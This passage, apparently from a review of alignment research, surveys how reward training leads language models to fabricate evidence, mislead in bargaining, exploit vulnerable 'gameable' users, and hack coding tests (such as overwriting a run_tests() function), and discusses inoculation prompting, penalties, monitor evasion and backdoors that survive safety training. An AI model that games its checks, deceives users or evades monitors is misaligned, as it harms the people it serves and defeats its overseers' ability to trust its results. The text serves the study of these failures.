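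Training on profit can make models less honest even when they do not start out honest. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had models bargain over groceries, sometimes with only one side knowing the other's price limit. A language model rated how honest the better-informed side was about its own limit, from 0 for outright lies to 4 for complete openness. Five models without any bargaining training, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 means misleading but technically true. Yet the uninformed side got the better deal with all five models. Training Qwen3-8B on its bargaining profit made it better at getting good deals and less honest.

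Bargaining is a mild case, since few people expect a buyer to reveal the most they would pay. Inventing evidence in a criminal trial is much worse, and training had a larger effect there. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models to act as prosecutors in cases from London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to convince a juror, played by another model. The prosecutor's reward was the rise in the juror's estimated probability of conviction, plus a small bonus for using the right format.

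With a juror who began at 10%, training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average gain from 49 to 86 percentage points. Fabricated claims rose from about one a game to more than six. Not all of them were lies in the ordinary sense, because models sometimes judged their own fabrications to be true when asked. They also became worse at spotting them as training continued. Further training in detecting fabrications did not reliably make the models more honest.

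### Whether anyone rewarded the truth

El and Zou say their results show that misconduct emerges even when models are explicitly told to be truthful. That is correct, but the instruction appeared only in the prompt. The personas compared two messages and chose the product they would buy, the candidate they would vote for or the post they would like. They had no source material to check the messages against. If a pitch said that a watch case was made of silicone and the product description didn't mention silicone, a persona had no way to notice.

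Training therefore did not reward truthfulness or penalize invented details. When most personas preferred a pitch with an invented detail, the model learned to produce that pitch even though it was instructed to stay true to the description. El and Zou suggest using their checks during training to suppress misconduct but did not test this. They also did not train a comparison group without the instruction, so their results cannot show how much misconduct the instruction prevented.

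### Advice for users who want to hear yes

When only some users reward bad conduct, a model can learn to exploit them while behaving properly with everyone else. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) call this conditional specification gaming in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*. As in Leike and colleagues' gridworld, where a supervisor was present in only half the episodes, an agent can learn when a rule applies.

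They trained 11 models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters in three environments:

- In Therapy Talk, the model plays a therapist whose patient has a problem such as heavy drinking.
- In Action Advice, a user asks a general chatbot whether to start something harmful, such as smoking.
- In Political QA, a user asks for the model's views on a political topic.

Half the users in each environment are "gameable", meaning they reward a harmful answer. A gameable patient wants a reason to drink, and a gameable political user wants agreement. The others want sound advice or a balanced answer. The model has to use clues to tell the two groups apart. In Therapy Talk, notes describe gameable patients as easily influenced. In the other two environments, the clue is how the user writes, for example whether they seem to be looking for approval.

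The training works much like that of Çağatan and Zhao's grid-world models, except that the model writes five answers to each message and another model scores them by predicting how satisfied the user would be. A separate judge rates each answer for harm from 1 to 10. The researchers measured exploitation as the average harm score with gameable users minus the average with other users, and took the largest gap each model reached during training.

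One model told a gameable user, a 23-year-old who wanted to work in fashion, to go ahead and smoke to stay thin, but it advised a cautious new parent to manage stress without cigarettes.

The next table shows how exploitation varied with model size and general capability. The figures are Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings. A value of 1 means larger or more capable models always exploited users more, and −1 means they always exploited them less.

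| Environment | Correlation with size | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy Talk | −0.84 | −0.63 |
| Action Advice | +0.81 | +0.90 |
| Political QA | +0.72 | +0.76 |

Larger models were safer as therapists but more exploitative as general advisers and in political conversations. The political result is the least robust, because leaving out one model could reduce the correlation between size and exploitative behavior to 0.12.

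### What reversed the effect of size

Therapy Talk and Action Advice both involve someone considering harmful behaviour, so Eshuijs and colleagues changed Action Advice step by step to make it more like Therapy Talk. They first cast the chatbot as a therapist, and larger models no longer exploited users more than smaller ones did. They then added notes describing gameable users as vulnerable, which made little clear difference. Finally, they gave both groups of users the same writing style, and the correlations came close to those in Therapy Talk, with larger models safer.

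The researchers' explanation is that larger models respond better to explicit signals for caution, such as a therapist's role or a note about a vulnerable patient, but are also better at picking up a hint in someone's writing and using it to earn reward. Which ability matters more depends on the environment. Some of the apparent effect of the therapist's role could have come from a different reward, because the researchers also changed the prompt of the model that predicted user satisfaction.

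In Therapy Talk, chat models of about 7 billion parameters exploited users very little. The researchers also trained two models of that size that had not been through instruction and safety training, and both exploited users about as much as the smallest chat models did. Size alone was therefore not enough to prevent exploitation. Earlier training had protected the chat models by making harmful answers unlikely.

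### Why safety tests failed to predict it

Designers would like to know before training which models will start exploiting users. Eshuijs and colleagues compared their results with seven measures of safety, such as bias and resistance to attempts to bypass safeguards. Most had little relation to exploitation. The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, built from the choose-your-own-adventure games, had correlations of 0.13, −0.05 and −0.28 in the three environments, none statistically significant. A discrimination test had significant correlations in two environments, but in opposite directions.

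The useful exception was a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion. Models that did well on it exploited users much less in Action Advice (correlation −0.87). In that environment, a model earns reward by working out what the user wants to hear, which is close to what the test measures. The test did not predict behaviour in Therapy Talk, where the notes identify the vulnerable patients.

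A safety test also measures how a model behaves before the new reward has had any effect. The 4-, 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen1.5 all began Therapy Talk with no gap between the two groups of users. The two larger models stayed fairly safe. The 4-billion-parameter model showed no increase in exploitative behavior for the first half of training, then became more exploitative than the smallest models. Tests at the start, or even a third of the way through, would have shown no difference between the three.

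These experiments used simulated users and fairly small, older models, so the pattern may not hold for the largest systems. The judge also measured only one kind of harm in each environment. A therapist model that never encourages drinking could still give bad advice in other ways.

### The case that an instruction cannot hold

The results from sales and trials suggest a general argument against relying on instructions:

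1. An instruction changes what the model reads but does not change the reward.
2. Training makes a model more likely to give the answers that earn more reward, whether or not they follow the instruction.
3. In some tasks, an answer that breaks the instruction earns more than any answer that keeps it.
4. With enough training, the model finds such answers.
5. The model therefore learns to break the instruction.

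An instruction left the reward unchanged in *Moloch's Bargain*, where the audience had no way to check for accuracy. Elsewhere, a designer can make the instruction affect the reward by also giving it to a judge and subtracting points for violations. Wei and colleagues got their best balance of persuasion and honesty by combining guidance on acceptable strategies with penalties for unacceptable ones and a few examples of honest persuasion. The models they trained this way were about as persuasive and honest as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. The penalty removes the reward for lying, and the guidance gives the model other strategies to try.

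The weakest step is the claim that breaking the instruction earns more reward than any honest answer could, which a designer has to establish for each task. In Therapy Talk, the larger models found answers that pleased gameable patients without encouraging them to drink. Asking the patient questions raised the reward, while refusing to answer or referring them to a professional lowered it. The harmfulness of an answer explained only about 5% of the variation in reward there, compared with 29% in Action Advice and 65% in Political QA. The low figure may partly reflect how few harmful answers the models gave, but it does suggest that a therapist model had other ways to score well. A model has far fewer other ways when a political user wants it to agree.

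Wei and colleagues found something similar in their trials. The strategies most closely associated with conviction included misrepresentation, fabricated evidence and pressure on the juror, but also logical argument and anchoring (setting an initial reference point for the juror's judgement). These correlations don't prove that an honest prosecutor could have matched a dishonest one, but they do show that the reward failed to separate the two. Where honest and dishonest answers score equally well, the reward neither discourages nor encourages following the instruction.

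The claim that training will find the profitable violation depends on how often the model tries one. Here an instruction can make a real difference. In Eshuijs and colleagues' setup, each model saw about 300 messages from gameable users and wrote five answers to each. If 10% of its answers were harmful at the start, the chance of at least one harmful answer to a message would be

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

and training would have about 123 messages on which to reinforce one. If an instruction cut the rate to 0.1%, the chance would fall to 0.5%, or one or two messages in the whole run. The model might finish training without learning that harmful answers pay.

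But a rare violation can still earn a high reward, and it becomes a little more common each time training reinforces it. In a run a hundred times as long, the model with the instruction would have as many chances to be rewarded for a violation as the other model had. The training method also matters. An earlier study of such users collected 160 conversations at a time and trained on the ten that scored best and the ten that scored worst. Eshuijs and colleagues point out that this lets even an unlikely harmful answer into the training data if it pleases the user enough.

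An instruction to be honest can hold during training if honest answers score as well as dishonest ones, or if training ends before the model finds a lie that scores higher. But the instruction alone doesn't lower the reward for a successful lie. A model rewarded for breaking one instruction may also learn to disregard similar instructions elsewhere. Inoculation prompting tries to reduce this risk by telling the model during training that the violation is allowed.

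## Allowing the violation during training

If designers cannot stop an environment from rewarding a violation, they can change the instructions to permit it. In inoculation prompting, they include this permission during training and leave it out when the model is in use. They hope that a model that has cheated only when permitted will behave better once the permission is removed.

Most of the research is on programming. The native objective rewards code that passes a set of tests, and the norm is to pass them by solving the problem. Exploiting a flaw in the tests to get the reward is a form of reward hacking.

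### How rewarded cheating spreads

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They trained models on coding tasks with exploitable tests. A model could pass, for example, by ending the program before the checks ran. The prompt hinted at such tricks, and training rewarded the model for using them.

The misconduct spread beyond the coding tasks. As Jose and Stastny (2026) summarise in *Shallow Beliefs*, the models also cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their trainers' aims. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of misconduct produces many other kinds. When the prompt described the cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated on the tests, but the wider misconduct did not follow. This prompt was the most reliable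 of the remedies that MacDiarmid and colleagues tried.

Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave it 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so honest solutions failed and cheating earned the reward. In runs where the model discovered this, it ended up cheating almost every time. They then averaged ten measures of misconduct, including whether the model would use blackmail to stop a monitoring system or invent evidence against a colleague. Models from the five runs without permission to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36, where higher is worse. In other runs, the training prompt included an added statement such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". Those models scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

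The effect of inoculation may depend on the model or setup. Jose and Stastny report that another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit.

### How inoculation prompting works

Two teams described the method in October 2025, in papers that share the main title *Inoculation Prompting*. Both used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate a fixed set of example answers. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, start with examples that teach something useful along with something unwanted, such as working Python code that cheats on tests. The procedure is:

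1. The designer writes several instructions that ask for the unwanted behaviour.
2. The designer tries each one on the untrained model and picks the one that produces the behaviour most often.
3. A program adds this instruction to every training prompt and leaves the example answers as they are.
4. The model trains on the altered prompts in the usual way.
5. In use, the model receives ordinary prompts, sometimes with an added instruction to behave well.

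In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to answer short maths questions in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then did both when answering unrelated questions. When every training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with ordinary lettering.

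The separation was imperfect, because inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also made it use capitals less. This side effect did not occur in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B.

Wichers and colleagues tested four unwanted behaviours: cheating on code tests, agreeing with users' wrong answers, relying on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, and writing abusive replies on Reddit. Inoculation reduced all four. In the coding experiment, every training example involved cheating, but with two of the four inoculation prompts, the model solved more problems correctly after training than before. It had apparently also learned from these examples to follow instructions and write valid code.

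The prompt's wording can matter a lot. In the experiment on agreeing with users, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training answers, so permitting a violation affects what it tries. The model may discover the violation sooner than it would if instructed against it. If a model writes 16 answers to each problem, raising its cheating rate from 0.09% to 5% raises the chance that at least one answer cheats from 1.4% to 56%. Recontextualisation avoids this by using two prompts. The model writes its answers under an ordinary prompt, and the training program then updates it as though it had written them under a prompt that allowed the violation. Azarbal and colleagues, whose work both October papers cite, found that this can reduce reward hacking in reinforcement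 learning.

### Why permission might limit what a model learns

Both teams propose that a behaviour the prompt already explains puts less pressure on the model to change in general. In supervised fine-tuning, the program tries to reduce

loss = −log π(y | x)

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives the example answer y to the prompt x. Consider only the choice of language. If the model would answer an English question in Spanish one time in a thousand, the loss from that choice is 6.9. After an instruction to speak Spanish, the probability might be 90% and the loss 0.1. The push towards Spanish is proportional to one minus the probability, so it falls from 0.999 to 0.1, about a tenth of its former strength. The push towards capitals is unchanged, because the instruction does not mention them.

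Several results support this account. Wichers and colleagues found that prompts that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally worked better as inoculation, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four comparisons. Tan and colleagues taught a model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then inoculated against Spanish about as well as the direct instruction did. The same method had a weaker effect with an assistant called Alice, who wrote in capitals.

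The account is incomplete. Some of Wichers and colleagues' prompts worked on a model that did not cheat when asked to, so those prompts cannot have worked by making cheating likely beforehand.

Emergent misalignment also seems to depend on what the training examples imply about the assistant. Tan and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, and found that adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced misconduct elsewhere. They suggest that without the instruction, the model treats the insecure code as evidence that it is a malicious assistant in general. But these models still wrote insecure code when the instruction was removed, so it had kept the misconduct from spreading as widely but had not taught them the norm against writing such code.

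Even if the meaning of the violation matters, teaching a model in advance that cheating on tests is harmless may not help. Jose and Stastny tried this with about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model adopted this view by every measure they used, defending it in debate and approving of its own cheating. After reinforcement learning, however, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misconduct, worse than every run without the documents. Explicit permission in the prompt still worked on this model, although one version was unreliable.

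The documents did steer later learning when they linked cheating to something new, such as a particular ethical stance. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than override the existing one between cheating and being a bad assistant. A model's stated opinion of a violation is therefore a poor predictor of what the model will learn from being rewarded for it.

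### Inoculation compared with penalties

*Steering RL Training*, published in December 2025, compares inoculation directly with penalties. The 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B had to solve medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. The prompt included the name of the function that would check the solution, run_tests(), but no warning that a model could replace it by writing a function of the same name that approved anything.

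Before training, the model cheated or tried to in 0.09% of its answers. It discovered the loophole within about 100 training steps. The researchers tried three remedies:

- With a penalty, an answer that a detector flagged as cheating lost as many points as a correct solution earned.
- With screening, the program discarded flagged answers, so they had no direct influence on training.
- With inoculation, a prompt encouraged the model to pass the tests by any means or to look for loopholes. The researchers removed it after training.

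They trained three models for each version of each remedy and then measured how often the models cheated:

| Training | Answers that cheated afterwards |
|---|---|
| No remedy | 79% |
| Penalty, perfect detector | About 0% |
| Screening, perfect detector | 0.9% |
| Penalty, detector correct 90% of the time | 15% |
| Penalty, detector that reads the model's internal activity | 0% |
| Inoculation | Few in some runs, nearly all in others |

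With a perfect detector, penalties and screening also produced agents that programmed better than agents trained in an environment without the loophole. Inoculation gave only modest protection, and the prompt that protected best also reduced programming performance the most.

Even perfect screening failed slightly. The detector flagged only answers that failed the real tests, so it let through correct solutions that also replaced the test function. These solutions became more common during training, and some outright cheating returned with them. Screening only removes the reward for cheating and doesn't discourage it as a penalty would.

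A conference version, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026), adds a medical chat environment that partly rewards the model for agreeing with patients. Its best remedies again kept cheating low without harming performance. The table's good result for the imperfect detector has held up less well. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) ran each condition ten times and found that penalties from realistic detectors mostly failed because models learned to evade them.

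Penalties also did better in *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026). Models had to combine given numbers to reach a target, but could cheat by editing the puzzle or the file that checked the answer. The researchers first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model, 1.2% of which cheated. Reinforcement learning then raised the 7-billion-parameter model's cheating rate to 96%.

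Inoculation nearly eliminated cheating once the instruction was removed, but the model's honest success rate fell early in training and only partly recovered. With penalties, cheating stayed below 20% and honest performance kept improving. Larger penalties also reduced cheating in ordinary programming tests, from 38% to 15% on one set of problems and from 14% to 3% on another. Removing the cheating examples before training worked best, keeping cheating near zero and raising honest success to about 78%.

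Detection was unusually easy in this environment, because cheating always meant editing a file. These comparisons therefore favour penalties where a detector is accurate and hard to evade. They also tested whether a model went on cheating at similar tasks, while MacDiarmid and colleagues were mainly concerned with the spread to other misconduct. Inoculation may be more useful for preventing that spread, especially from violations that a detector misses. But *Steering RL Training* notes that in Anthropic's experiments a penalty with a perfect detector also prevented it.

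### Whether the behaviour is only tied to the prompt

One objection is that inoculation may work partly because the prompt changes between training and testing. A model that always sees the same sentence in training may associate everything it learns with that sentence. Removing the sentence would then weaken all the new behaviour, including behaviour the sentence did not explain. This effect is called conditionalisation.

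If conditionalisation were the whole explanation, an irrelevant sentence would work as well as a permission, and both would suppress useful and unwanted behaviour alike. Rephrasing the permission in thousands of ways would also weaken the effect, because the model would have no fixed wording to associate with the behaviour.

Repeats of seven experiments based on the two October papers partly supported these predictions. Irrelevant prompts suppressed some learned behaviour in most of the setups, though not in the one with Spanish and capitals. A fixed inoculation prompt often suppressed the wanted behaviour too. Rephrasing it usually restored some of the wanted behaviour, but in most cases also brought back more of the unwanted behaviour. The repeats used fairly small models and one training run per condition, and their results could not show how much of the original effect came from conditionalisation.

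The original papers contain part of a reply. Tan and colleagues found that a placebo prompt, which closely resembled a working one but did not describe the insecure code, did not prevent misconduct from spreading. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions such as "Do not write any code in C#" worked much less well than requests to cheat. The fact that the prompt changed cannot by itself explain these differences.

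A defender could also accept that the behaviour is tied to the prompt and argue that this is the purpose of the method. If a model cheats only when told that it may, it will not cheat in deployment, where nobody tells it so. But the model may also cheat in response to cues other than the exact sentence used in training.

### When the permission reaches deployment

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested how broad such a condition can be. They used inoculation prompts while training models on insecure code, obvious lies and other misconduct. The models behaved well on the usual test questions, but misconduct returned when a prompt resembled the training prompt. Even harmless prompts of a similar form, or prompts with the opposite meaning, could trigger it. Tan and colleagues had similarly found that telling an inoculated model that it writes secure code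 could still bring out the wider misconduct.

This is a form of superficial compliance. The agent's behavior depends on the wording of the prompt, much as it depends on whether the supervisor is present in Leike and colleagues' absent supervisor gridworld. Tests with ordinary prompts cannot detect this, so testers need to include the permission itself, paraphrases of it, and prohibitions in the same style.

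Other remedies have the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations instead of using inoculation. Even when the code made up 90% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions. When the prompt asked for answers formatted as code, 25% were misaligned.

Results were somewhat better in the experiments most like Anthropic's training. Prompts generally triggered misconduct less often when the model trained on answers it had written itself or on examples that included reasoning, but they still triggered some in both cases.

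A user may also grant the permission deliberately. Wichers and colleagues tested six models, and inoculation made two of them more likely to produce the unwanted behaviour on request. One of the two also became more willing to follow harmful instructions in general. The researchers suggest adding examples in which the model refuses such requests.

### Violations that do harm in training

Permission is easiest to justify when the violation hurts nobody, such as when a model tricks a test program on an isolated computer. But a sales agent that trains on real customers would mislead them whether or not its prompt allowed it. Inoculation doesn't prevent this harm and may increase it, because permission encourages the agent to try the violation. To prevent it, a designer would have to move the training into a simulation, block the violation with a shield or stop rewarding it.

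Even in a simulation, the agent gets better at breaking the norm. A model that has practised deceiving simulated customers may keep that skill after the permission is gone. Inoculation is meant to affect when the model uses the skill rather than whether it has it.

The designer also has to know about the violation beforehand. General permission to cheat may not cover a subtle kind that nobody expected. Jose and Stastny cite earlier work by Jose in which complex behaviours needed quite specific prompts.

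### Long training

In two of their four settings, Wichers and colleagues saw signs that inoculation became less effective as training went on. They suspect that long training overrides the model's original understanding of the instruction, and suggest mixing in examples that maintain its general ability to follow instructions.

The mechanism is another reason for concern about longer training runs. If permission reduces the push towards a general change to a tenth of its size at each training step, a run ten times as long could deliver the same total push. The push should fade as the model learns the behaviour under the permissive prompt, so the total may never get that high. But the preliminary results came from short fine-tuning runs, and developers often train models with reinforcement learning for far longer.

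### Athletes, actors and bracketed morality

People also separate conduct inside a game from conduct outside it. A boxer who punches an opponent in the ring has not shown that they would punch strangers, and an actor who plays a murderer does not become more dangerous. In the board game Diplomacy, friends can betray each other because all the players have accepted that promises may be broken.

In the 1980s, the psychologists Brenda Bredemeier and David Shields described something like this in sport as "bracketed morality". They found that athletes reasoned more self-interestedly about dilemmas in sport than in everyday life, as though the game suspended some of their usual obligations. Inoculation prompting is meant to have a similar effect, so that the model treats a violation as part of an exercise.

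The bracket is limited even for people. Athletes may accept a hard tackle as part of the game and still condemn an attempt to injure someone. Their conduct in sport is also related to their conduct elsewhere. *Bracketed Morality Revisited* (Kavussanu et al., 2013) surveyed student athletes, who reported more antisocial behaviour towards opponents than towards other students at university. But those who behaved worse in sport generally also behaved worse at university. The survey cannot show whether sport affected their conduct elsewhere or whether the same people simply behaved badly in both places.

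Athletes also bring years of moral experience to the game, and clear signals, such as a whistle or the edge of a pitch, tell them when it starts and stops. A language model has to infer the boundary from text, so a user can imitate the signal by typing a sentence. Dubiński and colleagues' results show that a model can also put the boundary in the wrong place.

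## Whether learned compliance generalises

Inoculation prompting is meant to keep misconduct from spreading beyond training, whereas designers want compliance with a norm to spread. A sales agent that has learned not to mislead simulated customers should also be honest with real ones, and in tasks it wasn't trained on. There is a general argument that compliance with norms added to an environment will not generalise this way, however the designer adds them.

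### The argument that added norms stay superficial

1. Training strengthens whatever goes along with high reward.
2. Several dispositions earn the same reward in training, including following the norm and following it only where someone enforces it.
3. The native objective pays in every episode, while the norm matters only in some.
4. Training therefore teaches the agent to pursue the native objective everywhere, but gives it no reason to learn the norm more broadly than its enforcement reached.

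The claim about reward has a simple mathematical form. Biologists use the Price equation to track how a trait spreads through a population. In its simplest version,

Δz = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here Δz is the change in how common the trait is, w is the weight that selection gives each individual, w̄ is the average weight, and the covariance Cov(w, z) measures how much the weight and the trait vary together. Suppose 20% of a sales agent's pitches contain an invented claim, and those pitches win 60% of the time while honest ones win 50%. If training copies pitches in proportion to their wins, the share with an invented claim rises from 20% to about 23% in one round, although nobody set out to reward invention. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the equation to track language-model traits that the reward does not target.

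A penalty can reverse the sign of the covariance, so that honesty spreads instead. But the equation cannot distinguish two traits that always occur together. If a judge checks every pitch, "honest" and "honest when checked" describe the same pitches, so the two traits spread equally fast.

An agent that never breaks a norm during training could be doing so for several reasons, from following the norm to general timidity. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a programming model that sees how it could fake its test results, reasons that a grader would probably catch it, and solves the problem properly. It earns the same reward as a model that never considered cheating. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a family of motivations that fit the reward about equally well, of which wanting reward for its own sake is only one.

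In racing, the native objective affects the agent more often than the norm does. Gran Turismo Sophy earned reward for progress ten times a second, but the rule against ramming mattered only when another car was close. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) considers an assistant that can send a document or withhold it. In a simulated workplace that scores finished tasks, sending the document always earns reward, even when human judges would want the assistant to withhold it. The assistant therefore gets no practice at telling when to send the document and when to withhold it.

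### Objections to the argument

The premises don't fully support the conclusion. If a broad disposition and a narrow one earn the same reward, the reward doesn't favour either. Which one the agent ends up with must depend on something else, such as which is simpler to learn or which the agent had to begin with.

Language models may have an advantage here because they are pretrained on a great deal of text about honesty and fairness, so reinforcement learning can strengthen a concept they already have. Suppose a general commitment to honesty produces 30% of a model's answers, concern about the grader produces 1%, and the remaining answers are dishonest and earn nothing. If training multiplies the two rewarded shares by the same factor until they account for all answers, the general commitment will produce 97% of them. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* studies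 this dependence on the starting point, including what it calls rich-get-richer dynamics.

The same arithmetic works against honesty if the model starts with a stronger tendency to think about its grader. It also does not help a Pac-Man agent that starts with random moves and has no concept of a norm. Even when the norm has a head start, a model may learn to break it if doing so earns more reward. In El and Zou's experiments, models that could presumably tell truth from invention still learned to make things up when audiences preferred it.

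A designer can also correct the imbalance between the native objective and the norm by choosing which situations the agent practises. Sony AI, for example, had Sophy practise crowded starts, which are rare in ordinary races. How strongly training reinforces a norm depends on the size of the penalties as well as how often they apply. But more practice under enforcement does not distinguish an agent that follows the norm from one that only avoids penalties.

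Redwood Research suggests instead that inoculation prompting can let a well-behaved model earn nearly as much reward as a reward-seeking one, because the well-behaved model can exploit a flaw while staying within its instructions. Training would then be less likely to replace good motives with bad ones.

### Moral rewards in matrix games

Experiments with simple games give some evidence that moral training can transfer. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Tennant and colleagues trained language models on a repeated version with these payoffs, where the model's points come first:

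| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Model cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Model defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, defecting earns the model one more point whatever its partner does. One of the moral rewards was utilitarian and gave the model both players' points added together. Under this reward, cooperating earns 6 points if the partner cooperates and 4 if the partner defects, two more than defecting in either case. The other was deontological, based on the act rather than its results, and penalised the model for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated.

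Models learned moral strategies from these rewards. Some had first been rewarded for their own points and become selfish, but further training with a moral reward led them to give up the selfish strategy. Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on other matrix games, which have the same kind of payoff table with different numbers, and some of the moral strategies carried over.

*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games are too alike, and the training too long, to prove that the models had generalised. Games between two players who each have two options cover a narrow set of situations, and a model can apply what it learned in one such game to another without having any idea of fairness that would apply to a customer or a patient.

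Repeated games also make it hard to tell whether a model cooperates for moral reasons or out of long-term self-interest. Against a partner who copies the model's previous move, always cooperating earns 3 points a round, while always defecting earns 4 points in the first round and 1 point a round after that, so a selfish player who looks far enough ahead will cooperate too.

*Pedagogical Games* tests transfer between less similar tasks. The researchers used moral rewards to train a language model on purely numerical games with no moral language, then placed it in interactive environments with unrelated content. Harmful actions fell by up to 35%, but only after training on repeated public goods games whose difficulty suited the model's ability. Training on two-player reciprocity games, a group that includes the repeated prisoner's dilemma, did not produce this reduction.

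In a public goods game, players decide how much to pay into a shared pot, which grows and is then split equally. With four players and a pot that doubles, each coin a player pays in returns half a coin to that player and a total of one and a half coins to the others. Players can't easily punish one free-rider without hurting everyone else, so contributing is less likely to benefit a selfish player. This may be why the training transferred better, although other differences between the games could explain it. The 35% is the largest reduction, not an average.

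### Training on good conduct directly

OpenAI has reported broader transfer from training on realistic situations. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues built a set of these situations, in fields including health, science and education, around traits such as truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). After reinforcement learning on this set, the models improved across several alignment-related benchmarks.

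Samyani and Jozdien (2026), working outside OpenAI, obtained a similar result with one open model, GPT-OSS-20B. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, they wrote their own training situations, because OpenAI had not published its own, and trained the model for 100 steps, each with 32 prompts and 16 answers per prompt. The model behaved better in fields left out of training and on general alignment tests, and it became harder to corrupt with prompts that asked it to play a bad character. Two newer models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training data were not good enough for those models, or that the models had less room to improve.

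These results count against the view that reinforcement learning can teach only narrow compliance. But they come from an easier case, because the training rewarded the good conduct itself. A sales agent whose commission rises when it lies has to learn honesty despite that reward. A model could also do well on many honesty benchmarks by learning what graders look for.

### Skills and dispositions from competitive games

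If good conduct learned in training can generalise, bad conduct learned in a game might too. Models that learned to cheat on programming tests went on to misbehave elsewhere, but the same may not happen with models trained on games in which everyone expects deception.

Skills learned in games do transfer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GAMESMITH*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 29 families of two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Some are betting games with hidden information, where bluffing can pay. The model first learned to imitate a larger model playing against itself, then trained by playing against its own copies. The table gives its average score on 13 tests of mathematics, knowledge and reasoning:

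| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5 |
| Imitating the larger model on ordinary reasoning problems | 60.8 |
| Imitating the larger model's game play | 62.5 |
| The same game play, then self-play | 64.9 |

Most of the improvement came from imitating a stronger model, and imitation worked nearly as well without games. Game play added 1.7 points, and self-play another 2.4. None of the 13 tests measures honesty, so they don't show whether the model's honesty improved, worsened or stayed the same.

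Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, argue from a review of 18 papers that deception built for games carries over to fraud and disinformation. They point out that agents for social deduction games, where players hide their roles and try to expose each other, exploit trust in much the same way as a disinformation campaign. Their argument is about techniques that people could reuse, and it does not show that a model trained to lie in such a game will lie to a user who asks for medical advice.

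Starace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave deceptively only when a particular trigger appeared, then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training. The behaviour survived every method, and training against examples designed to provoke it taught the models to hide it better. The experiment shows that safety training can leave a conditional disposition in place, but the researchers had deliberately created this one.

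To test whether lying learned in a game generalises, researchers could train one model on a game that rewards lying and another on an equally difficult game that does not, then compare their honesty in unrelated tasks. Training a third model on the lying game with a penalty for lies would show whether a norm learned in the game also generalises.

### Agents that learn the wrong goal

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from training that never rewarded misconduct. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues described an agent trained to play a platform game that rewarded it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues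 a goal its designers did not intend.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how such goals build up over several stages of training. Their agents moved through small mazes and earned 1 point for reaching an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and lost 0.1 points for every other move. Twelve agents trained on one object each, and another 96 trained on one object and then a second. The researchers tested all 108 agents with every possible pair from 24 objects, including colours and shapes that were new to them, and recorded which object each agent reached first.

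Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent. In about 90% of held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often. Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour. Goals from the first stage also persisted after the second, even when the new goal had nothing in common with them.

Persistence could help a norm that the agent learns early. But Brown and Young found that an old goal can also interfere with a new one. If an agent trained on red crosses and then on red rings, its preference for red grew stronger and it learned less about rings than it would have without the shared colour. Similarly, an agent could learn less about a norm added late if habits learned from the native objective already earn most of the reward.

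The mazes are a mild test of persistence, because the first object was absent during the second stage and an agent lost nothing by staying attracted to it. When following a norm lowers an agent's score, training constantly pushes the agent to break it. As the Pac-Man example in the section on curricula showed, restraint can fade once a penalty stops and the agent learns how much violations raise its score.

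### Models that side with their grader

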